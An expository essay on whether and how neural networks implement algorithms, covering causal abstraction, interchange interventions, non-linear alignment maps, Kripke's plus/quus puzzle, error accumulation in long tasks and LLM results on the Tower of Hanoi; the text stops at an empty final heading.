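A cup of coffee cools from 80 degrees to 75, 71 and 68. Adding 11 and 6 in binary (1011 and 0110) with the carry rule also involves four states, one for each column. We can map 80 degrees to the state for the first column, 75 degrees to the state for the second, and so on, so that the coffee passes through the algorithm's states in the right order. If such a mapping is enough to implement an algorithm, the coffee has added 11 and 6.

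Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 made this kind of objection famous. If any mapping counts as an implementation, nearly every changing object implements nearly every algorithm, so it means nothing to say that a particular network implements one.

David Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a mapping must hold for what would have happened as well as for what did happen. If the upper number had been 1010, the carry rule would have written 0 instead of 1 in the first column, but the coffee would have cooled the same way. The mapping must also match separate parts of the algorithm's state, such as the carry and the written digit, to separate parts of the system, and those parts must affect one another as the rules require. In the coffee, a single temperature stands for both the carry and the digit, so nobody can change the carry without changing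 the digit. The network of four columns with hand-set weights meets both conditions. It responds to every pair of four-bit numbers as the rule requires, and each carry is a separate number that feeds into the next column.

### Swapping a state between two runs

Chalmers's conditions concern causes and effects, and researchers now test them in trained networks with a method called causal abstraction. The method treats both the algorithm and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. The algorithm's variables might be the carry and the digits, and the network's are the outputs of its units. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and lets the rest of the model run as usual.

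Let τ be a map from the network's states to the algorithm's states, and let ω be a map from interventions on the network to interventions on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ(Run(network after *i*)) = Run(algorithm after ω(*i*)).

Changing the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm.

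Researchers usually test this with an interchange intervention. They run the network on two inputs, a base and a source, copy one internal state from the source run into the base run, and let the base run finish. If the network implements the algorithm, its output should match what the algorithm gives after the same swap. In ordinary decimal addition, for example, the base might be 27 + 64, where the carry from the ones column is 1, and the source 18 + 11, where it is 0. If the algorithm adds 27 and 64 but uses the carry from 18 + 11, it gives 81 instead of 91. A network that implements this algorithm should also give 81 when the state that holds its carry is replaced with the one from the source run. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

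The linear unit with two weights of 1, which adds correctly without carrying, fails this test. It computes only the total, so copying 29 into the run for 27 + 64 makes it output 29.

### Doubling first or adding first

The swap does not always separate two algorithms. Morrison's two recipes, 2(*x* + 1) and 2*x* + 2, differ only in their intermediate value. With 1 as the base and 3 as the source, the swap makes both recipes output 8, because the first computes 2 × 4 and the second computes 6 + 2.

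| | 2(*x* + 1) | 2*x* + 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate value for the base, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Intermediate value for the source, 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Output for the base after the swap | 2 × 4 = 8 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| Output after setting the intermediate value to 4 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

After the swap both recipes give 8, which is the answer for 3. All the information about the input passes through one number, so replacing that number has the same effect as replacing the input. Swapping a carry is informative because the digits also affect the answer without passing through the carry, so the result mixes two runs.

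Setting the intermediate value to 4 distinguishes the recipes only if the experimenter already knows how the network encodes a 4. Suppose a unit outputs *x* + 1 and the next layer doubles it. Someone could read the unit's output *v* as standing for 2(*v* − 1), which is 2*x*. On that reading, setting the unit to 4 sets the intermediate value to 6, and the recipe 2*x* + 2 then adds 2 to get 8, which is what the network outputs. The same network can therefore be read as implementing either recipe, and choosing between them depends on which readings of its internal states are legitimate.

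Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that each network has one right explanation of how it works. An explanation is faithful, in their sense, to the extent that it closely matches the network's intermediate values at each layer, not just its outputs. But a network's internal values are unlabelled numbers, so someone has to decide what they stand for before comparing them with an algorithm's values.

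### Looking for variables in mixtures of units

In a network built by hand, a group of units can represent a single variable of an algorithm and nothing else. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that decides whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm compares the objects in the first pair, then those in the second, and then the two results. One unit in the network computes R(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and another computes R(*x*₂ − *x*₁), where R is the ReLU function. Both are zero exactly when the first two objects match, so together these units represent the first comparison.

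Training rarely gives each of an algorithm's variables its own group of units. When Geiger and colleagues examined a network trained on this task, they found no groups of units that matched the algorithm's variables. They found a match after rotating the space of the units' outputs, which means looking at weighted combinations of units instead of single units. For example, if one unit holds *c* + *d* and another holds *c* − *d*, neither equals *c*, but half their sum does. An experimenter can change *c* without changing *d* by adding the same amount to both units.

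Distributed alignment search finds such combinations by using gradient descent to train a reversible map, called the alignment map, from the units' outputs to a new set of variables. The map is trained so that swaps produce the answers predicted from the algorithm. The search needs some restriction on the maps, and most studies have allowed only rotations or other linear maps.

### A theorem that lets every algorithm in

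The definition of causal abstraction does not require the map to be linear. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be non-linear, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves the task, provided the network meets some fairly mild conditions. The theorem covers interventions that use values the system can reach on some input or after some earlier swap, the kind experimenters make.

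| Assumption | Why Sutter and colleagues think it reasonable |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on | This is true of texts and of digital images |
| No two inputs leave the network in the same state at any layer | For transformers with random real-valued weights, it holds with probability 1 |
| At every layer, some state leads to each possible output | It can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs |
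| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer | Large networks have far more units than most algorithms have variables |
| The network solves the task | Few people would look for an algorithm in a network that gives wrong answers |

In the proof, the map itself computes the algorithm. Each input produces a distinct network state, so the map can identify the input from the state and compute the value the algorithm's variable would have for it. The map stores that value in one place and the information about everything else in the spare place. After a swap, the two places hold information from different inputs. The map then converts this combination back into a network state that the later layers will turn into the answer the algorithm requires. The assumption about outputs guarantees that such a state exists.

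The condition that no two inputs share a state is needed because a map cannot distinguish inputs that do. A linear unit with two weights of 1 outputs 91 for both 27 + 64 and 30 + 61, but only the first sum needs a carry, so no map can recover the carry from the output. Discarding information can therefore rule out some algorithms even when maps are unrestricted. Large networks tend to discard little information, so in practice this excludes few of the disputed cases.

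Sutter and colleagues also trained reversible neural networks to serve as such alignment maps. One experiment used small networks, with three layers of 16 units, trained to compare two pairs. With linear maps, the accuracy of the swaps fell sharply in the third layer, which earlier researchers might have taken as a sign of where the network makes its comparisons. The drop disappeared with the more flexible maps. The most flexible maps reached an accuracy of more than 80 per cent even on untrained networks with random weights.

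Another experiment used Pythia, a family of language models released at many stages of training. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Ben found a key, and Ben gave it to", where the right answer is Ann. The proposed algorithm has a single internal variable, which records whether the last name in the sentence repeats the first or the second, and outputs the name that was not repeated. For Pythia models with random weights, the maps reached an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent. These models cannot do the task, and of the fully trained models only the two larger ones, with 160 and 410 million weights, had learned it. The result therefore goes further than the theorem, which assumes a network that gives right answers. A random network passes along information about the names, and an alignment map with eight layers of its own can do the remaining computation.

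Two of the findings show limits to what the maps can do. On the comparison task, maps for an algorithm that copies the first object into a variable never exceeded about 50 per cent accuracy, apparently because the maps were too small. The maps also failed when the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, because they had learned something about particular names rather than a general way to find the algorithm's variable. Sutter and colleagues suggest that success on new inputs could help to distinguish a real finding from memorisation by the map, but they know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. In the largest model they tested, the accuracy of linear maps rose and fell with the model's own performance. This makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn that intuition into an argument.

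### Accepting the theorem

Geiger and colleagues, who defend causal abstraction, allow complicated maps, at least for the bare claim that a network implements an algorithm. They define implementation relative to a class of permitted maps, and they are willing to let that class contain every reversible map.

A small circuit that compares two pairs, like the network above, shows how much this allows. One part, D₁, registers whether the first pair matches. Another part, D₂, computes the final answer from all four inputs in a single step, and the output copies D₂. No part registers whether the second pair matches. But D₁ and D₂ agree exactly when it does, so a translation can define the missing variable as "D₁ agrees with D₂". Under this translation, the circuit implements the algorithm that makes two comparisons and then compares the results. The corresponding interventions are odd. To make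 the algorithm treat the first pair as a match, an experimenter has to set D₁ to 1 and also rewire D₂ so that it depends only on the second pair.

Geiger and colleagues argue that the many people who would say the circuit does not really work this way are judging which explanations are good, not whether the circuit implements the algorithm. On their view, a causal explanation lets us say what would happen if things were different, and control the system accordingly. The translation lets us do both, since each change to the algorithm has a corresponding change to the circuit, and we can change one variable without disturbing the others. They conclude that anyone who wants to rule out such translations needs a different reason, such as a theory of which properties are natural or of what internal states represent.

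Geiger and colleagues restrict maps because they want explanations to support predictions. Suppose a child can compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces, and someone explains this by saying she compares each pair and then compares the results. If the explanation is right, she should also manage with arrows pointing up or down, once she can tell these apart. But this prediction is justified only if the arrows feed into the same internal states that the faces did. There is no reason to expect that if the supposed variable exists only under a contrived translation fitted to shapes and faces. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped to predict how language models would handle new versions of a task, such as prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. They expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and the task,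 and do not claim it will always be linearity.

This reply creates a problem for anyone who hoped to apply a proof about an algorithm to a trained network. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues assumes that the network answers every input correctly, and the proof then constructs a map to fit. We therefore learn nothing new about the network's answers from knowing that it implements the algorithm in this bare sense. A proof about the algorithm is useful only if someone can establish the mapping without already knowing all the answers, and that again requires a restriction on maps.

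### An idle unit that passes for a carry

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that restricting the maps to linear ones does not solve the problem either. The difficulty arises when a network contains information it does not use.

Suppose the linear unit that adds two numbers without carrying sits beside an idle unit whose output *g* is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9, and −1 otherwise. The idle unit has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect any answer. Let *t* be the total. A reversible linear map lets us describe the network's state by two new variables, *u* = *g* and *w* = *t* − 5*g*. For 27 + 64, *u* is 1 and *w* is 91 − 5 = 86. For 18 + 11, *u* is −1. An experimenter who copies *u* from the second run into the first gets *t* = *w* + 5*u* = 86 − 5 = 81, which is the correct result under the carry rule when the carry is removed. Copying *u* in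 the other direction correctly adds a carry, turning 29 into 39, and a swap between two sums that both need a carry changes nothing. The network therefore passes every interchange test for the carry, even though it adds without carrying.

The map has joined two unrelated things. One is a direction that discriminates, meaning that the network's state along it depends on whether the sum needs a carry. The other is a direction that steers, meaning that pushing the state along it changes the answer. In normal use, nothing connects them. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever a network has a discriminating direction for some property of the input and a steering direction for some output, as long as the states are clustered tightly enough. The condition is

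gap / spread > (*m* + δₛ) / 2δ_d.

The spread is the largest distance between two inputs of the same class along the discriminating direction, and δ_d is the smallest distance from any input to the midpoint between the classes. Along the steering direction, δₛ is the distance at which the output is sure to change. The gap is the smallest distance from any state to that threshold, and *m* is the largest distance from any state to zero. They also prove a version for rotations, under stricter conditions.

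Their experiments suggest that real language models contain such pairs of directions. In one, they invented a grammar rule in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural verbs. All the subjects were singular. A linear map only slightly more flexible than a rotation made a Pythia model with about a billion weights appear to follow this rule, in that swapping the subject's gender strongly shifted the verb between singular and plural.

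The other main experiment concerned the carry itself in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets more than 99 per cent of two-digit sums right. Earlier researchers had proposed a carry variable for this model but could not find it with rotations. Using the slightly more flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues found two dimensions that passed the swap test. When they moved the model's state around within these dimensions, one direction separated the sums that need a carry from those that do not, while a perpendicular direction raised or lowered the answer by ten. Removing both dimensions reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so it can add almost as well without its supposed carry. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at 99.1 per cent.

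For comparison, they looked at a rule that English does have, that a plural subject takes a plural verb. Here the sentences already lay in the region of the space that produces the right verb, and the direction that separated them was also the direction that steered the model. Experimenters can therefore check this as well as the accuracy of swaps. Neither check is conclusive. A model can sometimes make up for a missing component, so good performance after removal is strong evidence, but not proof, that the component was idle. And Sutter and colleagues do not fully define when two directions are causally unrelated. They offer conditions that they consider sufficient but not always necessary, such as that the directions concern unrelated properties of the training data.

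### Judging the algorithm by what the network learns next

The tests so far look for parts of the network that correspond to the algorithm's variables. Morrison thinks researchers have found few such parts, perhaps because networks rarely have them. He proposes that how quickly a network learns other tasks makes it true that the network implements an algorithm.

If a network implements 2*x* + 2, it can learn 4*x* + 2 with one adjustment, multiplying by four instead of two, but needs two adjustments to learn 4*x* + 4. If it implements 2(*x* + 1), it needs one adjustment to learn 4*x* + 4, which is 4(*x* + 1), and two to learn 4*x* + 2, which is 4(*x* + ½). If it has only memorised four answers, it must change all four in either case and should not learn one mapping faster than the other.

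Morrison tried this on two small networks that had the same design but different random starting weights. Each had one input, layers of eight, four and eight units, and one output. He trained both on 2*x* + 2 until the error fell below 0.1, and then retrained them on six other mappings. One network learned 4*x* + 4, 8*x* + 8 and 12*x* + 12 faster, and the other learned 4*x* + 2, 8*x* + 2 and 12*x* + 2 faster. By his definition, the first does not implement 2*x* + 2 but might implement 2(*x* + 1), and the second does not implement 2(*x* + 1) but might implement 2*x* + 2.

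The definition can therefore distinguish two recipes that an interchange of states cannot. It also needs no alignment map, so the theorem about unrestricted maps doesn't affect it. But a chain of linear units can use other recipes too, because it can compute 2(*x* + *b*) + *c* with any *b* and *c* for which 2*b* + *c* = 2. When *b* is 1, this is Morrison's 2(*x* + 1), and when *b* is 0, it is 2*x* + 2. When *b* is ½ and *c* is 1, changing the multiplier alone leads to 4*x* + 3, which was not among the six mappings. Gradient descent need not arrive at a *b* of exactly 0 or 1, so a network that learns 4*x* + 4 faster than 4*x* + 2 may only be closer to 2(*x* + 1) than to 2*x* + 2.

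Morrison's definition makes the algorithm a network implements depend on the learning rule and data that would be used to train it. Two copies of a network with identical weights could therefore implement different algorithms because their owners plan to use different learning rules, even though the copies go through the same states on every input. Morrison accepts this dependence and argues that it is less objectionable than it first appears. However, it separates implementing an algorithm from executing it in the sense of passing through its steps. Learning speed may be better as evidence of how a network is organised than as a definition of running an algorithm.

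### Shorter descriptions

Another way to exclude contrived answers is to count the length of a description. Seiller says that a program implements an algorithm if one can obtain the program by replacing each step of the algorithm with a smaller program that carries out that step, and joining these together. By this standard, the full list of a network's matrices is already an algorithm that the network implements. Seiller considers such a description uninformative, because an algorithm should be something that people can understand and pass on. He therefore asks whether a program has a succinct algorithm, meaning one with

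size(algorithm) ≤ *f*(size(program)),

where *f* is a function that grows more slowly than its argument, such as a square root.

Most programs do not have a succinct algorithm. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of 10,000 bits, but fewer than 2¹⁰¹ descriptions of 100 bits or less. If a fixed procedure turns each description into one program, short descriptions can account for only a tiny share of the programs. Seiller infers that we should not expect a network with arbitrary weights to have a succinct algorithm. This does not establish whether a trained network has one, because gradient descent does not produce weights at random and the counting argument does not cover which weights it tends to produce.

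This argument depends on the fixed procedure. If each step could be implemented in any way, "add the two numbers" would be a one-step algorithm for every adding program, including the lookup table and the carry rule. All the detail would be in the instructions for implementing the algorithm. Unrestricted alignment maps have the same problem. The carry rule has only eight rows, but the map needed to find it in an unsuitable network may be longer than a table of all the answers. A fair measure would add the length of the map to the length of the algorithm. Researchers have tried similar measures for probes, which are small models trained to read information out of a network's states. According to Sutter and Minder's paper, the debate over these measures ended without agreement on how to weigh simplicity against accuracy.

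### Denying that networks implement algorithms

Morrison lists Patricia and Paul Churchland, in books from 1986 and 1989, and Lillicrap and Kording, in *What Does It Mean to Understand a Neural Network?* (2019), among the philosophers and neuroscientists who deny that we can understand neural networks in terms of algorithms. He suggests that they may have been dissatisfied with the available definitions, which either depend only on inputs and outputs or require matching parts that most networks seem to lack.

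The denial that networks run programs is too strong as a claim about all networks, since Siegelmann and Sontag's universal network runs programs. If the claim is limited to networks produced by gradient descent, it can be tested against evidence. Researchers have described circuits for modular addition in some small trained networks, and a single convincing case is enough to refute a general denial. It could still be true that most of what a large network does has no description much shorter than its weights. Seiller's counting argument shows that this would be true of weights picked at random, so those who think trained networks are different need to explain why.

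### When two algorithms are the same

Asking which of several algorithms a network implements assumes an agreed way to count algorithms. One natural proposal is to group programs together when they express the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich argue against this in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* (2008). Seiller does too, because a program for the stricter version of Euclid's algorithm also implements the looser one.

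Another difficulty is deciding whether an algorithm includes the objects it works on. Euclid applied his method to whole numbers in Book VII of the *Elements* and to magnitudes such as lengths in Book X, and mathematicians now also apply it to polynomials. If the objects are part of the algorithm, these are different algorithms. Seiller's solution is to define the operations by the laws they obey, so that the same algorithm covers every kind of object for which the laws hold. He allows both ways of counting algorithms, since each is useful for some purposes.

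A network can therefore implement many algorithms at once without any contrived mapping. Geiger and colleagues give an example from training. Stochastic gradient descent is a general method, Adam is a version that fixes how the weights change, and a working program must also fix the learning rate. A computer that runs the program implements all three descriptions, which are compatible because each adds detail to the one before. Unrestricted maps, however, also allow incompatible descriptions of the same network at the same level of detail, such as one algorithm that carries and another that does not.

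The order of the steps is a detail that matters especially for networks. Merge sort splits a list in two, sorts each half and merges the results. Seiller points out that the usual description leaves open which half to sort first, so a program may sort either half first or both at the same time. A network whose layers sorted both halves in parallel could implement merge sort as usually described, but not a stricter version that requires the left half to be sorted before the right half is started.

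## Does a system that makes mistakes still execute the algorithm?

Most tests of implementation start from a network that gives right answers, but every physical machine sometimes gives wrong ones. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display cannot add 1 to 99,999,999, and a stray particle can flip a bit in its memory and spoil a sum. We still say that the calculator adds, so we need a reason to say that a neural network that gets 22 + 13 wrong does or does not add.

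### Competence and performance

In 1965, the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language's grammar, from performance, what the speaker actually says and understands. Performance also depends on memory, attention and tiredness. People lose track of very long sentences, but linguists do not conclude that grammar sets a maximum length. Calling a calculator an adding machine is a similar idealisation, because it describes what the machine would do with enough digits and no faults.

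An idealisation needs support from the way the machine works, because otherwise it could excuse any mistake. A simple calculator is limited by its number of columns, but it treats every column alike, so an engineer can make it add nine-digit numbers by adding a ninth column and leaving the other eight alone. A flipped bit also has a cause outside the rule for adding, and shielding makes such faults rarer. But when the tanh formula gives 34 for 22 + 13, the error is in the function itself, so computing the formula with more digits does not change the answer.

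A machine can therefore make mistakes and still implement an algorithm, if the mistakes come from something that could be changed without changing the algorithm's rules. The definition of execution already allows for limits of memory and time. A flipped bit is different because it makes the machine fail to execute a step. That run departs from the algorithm, but the machine is still organised to carry it out.

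### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), asked what makes it true that anybody adds at all. He invented a function called quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57; 5 otherwise.

Suppose someone has never added a number as large as 57. All their past answers fit quus as well as plus. They now work out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic objects that they have always meant quus by "+", so the answer should be 5. Kripke asks which fact about the person proves the sceptic wrong. Their past answers do not, and neither do any instructions they gave themselves, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the instructions in the same way.

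One reply is that the person meant plus because they were already disposed to say 125 before anyone asked. Kripke objects that our dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too long for anyone to take in during a lifetime. We are also disposed to make mistakes, so this reply implies that someone who regularly forgets to carry is correctly computing some other function. Besides, a disposition is a fact about what a person will answer, whereas meaning plus determines what they ought to answer.

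A defender can appeal to the answers the person would give if they had unlimited memory and made no mistakes. Kripke replies that nobody knows what someone with a vastly enlarged brain would say, and that it is circular to stipulate that they would keep following the rule they meant. The philosopher Jerry Fodor answered in 1990 that Kripke demands too much, since physicists accept laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would happen if such gases existed.

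A trained network's dispositions are unusually easy to study, because anyone with a copy can test it on any input it accepts. But if its dispositions determine which function it is supposed to compute, a network with scattered errors perfectly computes a function that includes those errors, and it can never be wrong. Calling an output a mistake therefore requires a standard from outside the network's behaviour. For machines, Kripke finds this standard in the designer's intentions, which determine whether a slipping gear counts as a malfunction. Engineers who train a network to add intend it to give correct sums, but they do not choose its program, so their intention determines which answers are wrong but not which internal steps are.

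Looking inside the network helps with part of the problem. A network that computes quus needs a part that detects when a number has reached 57 and then overrides the sum. A chain of carry units has no such part, so someone who understood both networks could tell them apart without testing any number above 56. Kripke's sceptic can still ask why the units' states should stand for binary digits, which is the problem of which mappings to allow.

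W. V. Quine made a related distinction in 1970. Behaviour fits a rule if the rule describes it correctly, but a rule guides behaviour only if the person knows the rule and can state it. Two different grammars may allow exactly the same sentences, and a native speaker's behaviour then fits both. Quine was suspicious of Chomsky's claim that speakers unconsciously follow one grammar rather than another. In the terms used here, fitting is weak equivalence. Execution also requires the algorithm's steps to correspond to causes inside the machine. Guidance is too strict a condition for execution, because a calculator executes algorithms but cannot state any rules. A language model with a procedure in its prompt comes closer to guidance, because it can usually repeat the rule. Experimenters can measure whether it then follows the rule.

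### Three kinds of error

A system that departs from an algorithm may have a wrong rule, run out of some resource, or slip at a step.

| Kind of error | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | A pupil never carries, so 27 + 64 comes to 81 | The same mistake recurs on similar sums, and some other rule predicts it |
| Resource limit | A calculator runs out of digits | Errors begin at a certain size and disappear when the system gets more memory or time |
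| Noisy step | A flipped bit changes a carry | Errors are scattered, and a majority vote over several attempts removes most of them |

Repeating a run does not reliably show whether a mistake is a slip or the result of a wrong rule. A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and the software around it can either draw a token at random or always take the most probable one. With the second setting, known as temperature zero, every run on the same input gives the same output if the arithmetic is exactly repeatable. A slip caused by slightly inaccurate weights then recurs every time and looks like a wrong rule. Experimenters can check by changing something that the algorithm ignores, such as the wording of the question. If the mistake disappears, a fixed wrong rule probably didn't cause it.

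### How errors build up

If each step is right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, a run of *n* steps is entirely correct with probability *p*ⁿ. With 99.9 per cent accuracy per step, a system gets through 1,000 steps without a mistake only about 37 per cent of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to give the number of steps a system can complete with a chosen success rate *s*:

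*n* ≈ ln *s* / ln *p*.

If errors are independent, a system that is 99 per cent accurate at each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. Making errors ten times rarer makes the run about ten times longer, so 99.9 per cent accuracy gives about 693 steps. An even chance of completing a million steps requires an error rate of about 7 in 10 million.

These figures assume that the error rate is constant and that the system never corrects itself. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of language-model agents that take long series of actions, calls independent errors a useful null model but not a confirmed law. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a more general formula, in which the chance of completing *N* steps without failing is the product of (1 − λₜ) over those steps. Here λₜ is the chance of failing at step *t* after getting that far, and it can rise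 or fall during a run. The paper cites an analysis of 2,518 runs in which agents often failed to recover from a first mistake and rarely caught their own errors.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the formula for independent errors fits language models poorly on tasks such as addition and reversing a list. They suggest that attention is slightly inaccurate when a text contains many similar tokens. Because the same weights process every token, the inaccuracies are related and add up as the task gets longer. The model outputs a wrong token when the total error crosses a threshold. Accuracy then depends on the length *c* of the task and two numbers fitted to the data, a noise rate *r* and the number *q* of directions in which the error can point. For *q* = 2, their formula reduces to

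accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)).

If *r* is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent at length 50, 63 per cent at 100 and 22 per cent at 200. If errors were independent and accuracy at length 100 were still 63 per cent, it would be 80 per cent at 50 and 40 per cent at 200. On Raju and Netrapalli's account, a model can therefore be almost perfect on short tasks and fail on tasks only a few times longer.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. It fitted most of the results well and failed completely in one case. They offer it as an alternative to the view that reasoning collapses on long tasks. But a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many declines of this shape, and they derived the formula by assuming that the model has the right algorithm with slightly wrong parameters. They also report some evidence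 that models use inconsistent algorithms for arithmetic.

### Restoring values to the nearest symbol

A processor that performed a billion operations a second with an error rate of 7 in 10 million would make about 700 mistakes every second. Digital machines avoid this by restoring each value to the nearest symbol. In one long-established family of chips, a logic gate reads any voltage below 0.8 volts as 0 and any voltage above 2 volts as 1, but it outputs less than 0.4 volts for 0 and more than 2.4 volts for 1. A disturbance of less than 0.4 volts between gates therefore doesn't change the result. Small errors cannot add up because each gate restores the voltage, so only a single large disturbance can change a bit.

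Storing extra copies can protect a machine against large disturbances. If a machine keeps three copies of a bit, and each flips with probability 0.001, the majority is wrong about 3 times in a million. Over 1,000 such steps, the chance of a perfect run rises from 37 per cent with one copy to 99.7 per cent with three. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) observe in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that error correction lets us pretend that digital computation is deterministic, although bits are lost and flipped all the time.

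The carry network with hand-set weights does not correct errors in its carries. Suppose a column receives the digits 1 and 0 and a carry of 0.1 instead of 0. The sum is 1.1, so the outgoing carry is R(0.1) − R(−0.9) = 0.1, and the error passes to the next column unchanged. If every column adds another 0.1 of error, the carry reaches 0.5 after five columns and no longer stands for either 0 or 1. An extra unit between columns that computes clip(2*x* − 0.5) prevents this by turning every value below 0.25 into exactly 0 and every value above 0.75 into exactly 1. This flattening at both ends is called saturation, and a steep S-shaped unit has nearly the same effect. The number that encodes a whole stack cannot be protected this way, because rounding it to 0 or 1 would erase the stack.

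A transformer also restores values when it writes a token. Its last layer gives every token a score, and taking the token with the highest score (argmax) discards smaller differences. If a model writes "carry 1" in its chain of thought, its next pass starts from those exact tokens rather than from numbers that approximate them. Written text can therefore serve as a digital memory. But if the model writes a wrong token, later passes use that as data too, and drawing tokens at random occasionally selects an unlikely one. Writing tokens also doesn't make attention more accurate, which is why errors can still grow with length in Raju and Netrapalli's model. Learned systems can still be reliable, and some trained controllers have stayed correct for tens of millions of steps.

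### Giving a language model the procedure

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Their accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi fell to almost zero at around eight or nine disks.

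Shojaee and colleagues then put an algorithm in the prompt. It moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to the target, and moves the rest on top of it, using the same method for each smaller stack. The models still failed at about the same number of disks, so Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble carrying out steps as well as discovering them.

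Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that some of the failures came from the design of the tests. A move takes about ten tokens, so the limit of 64,000 tokens allows solutions for at most 12 or 13 disks. Some models also stopped early, writing that they did so to save space. The larger versions of the River Crossing puzzle had no solution, but the scoring still marked models as having failed them. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also criticises the use of unsolvable puzzles. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always wrote a correct one, though he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

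In a revision of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues removed the unsolvable puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi tests with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the models already failed River Crossing with three pairs of people, which takes only 11 moves. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes 255 moves, and the first error typically came around move 40 or 50, long before the output limit. With the temperature set to zero, DeepSeek-R1 failed at eight disks instead of nine.

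The output limit cannot explain an illegal move that early, and Lawsen notes that the collapse came before the limit. His programming test shows that the models could state the algorithm, but in that test a computer would execute it. However, the recursive procedure is awkward to follow in text because it requires remembering which smaller stacks are still unfinished. The test that supplied an algorithm for another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, is weaker evidence, because the pseudocode describes a search that tries moves and backtracks from dead ends. Such a search can take far more steps than the solution has moves.

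The Tower of Hanoi results also do not fit a constant error rate. A first error around move 45 suggests an error rate of about 2 per cent per move. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time, so its error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle, even though the algorithm uses the same rule at every size.

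Sinha and colleagues removed planning from the task. Their prompt contained a dictionary that assigned each of its common words a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models tested got the first turn right. But without a chain of thought, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

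Sinha and colleagues then edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. They counted an answer as correct if it properly updated the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The more earlier errors the conversation contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Random slips alone cannot explain it, because in the algorithm the next total depends only on the current total and the new number. Qwen3 models that used a chain of thought did not show the effect.

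Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single reply with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps, which is about 150 times the rate that would give it an even chance of completing a million steps without error. A correct sum does not prove that the model kept a running total, since it could have added the numbers in groups or in a different order.

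### A million moves, one at a time

Meyerson and colleagues used gpt-4.1-mini to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They did this by having the model produce only one move and the resulting position in each call. Each prompt contained a strategy, the current position and the previous move. The software discarded badly formatted or very long replies, because these were more often wrong, and repeated the call for each move until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.

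If the right answer has probability *p* and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins a vote with a required lead of *k* with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

For *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the vote picks the wrong move about once in a billion moves, so the whole run has a 99.9 per cent chance of success. The required lead grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. Voting works if the errors are mostly random, and they seem to have been here. When Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 steps, it never got the same step wrong in both runs.

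The complete system executed the procedure, but ordinary software kept track of the position, started each call and counted the votes. The model only had to work out one move at a time. Schuurmans and colleagues divided the work in a similar way, but they tested every rule that any run could need. The twenty-disk run visited about a million of roughly 3.5 billion possible positions, so it is strong evidence that the model is reliable along one route, but not an exhaustive test of the model's rule.

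### Results from 2026

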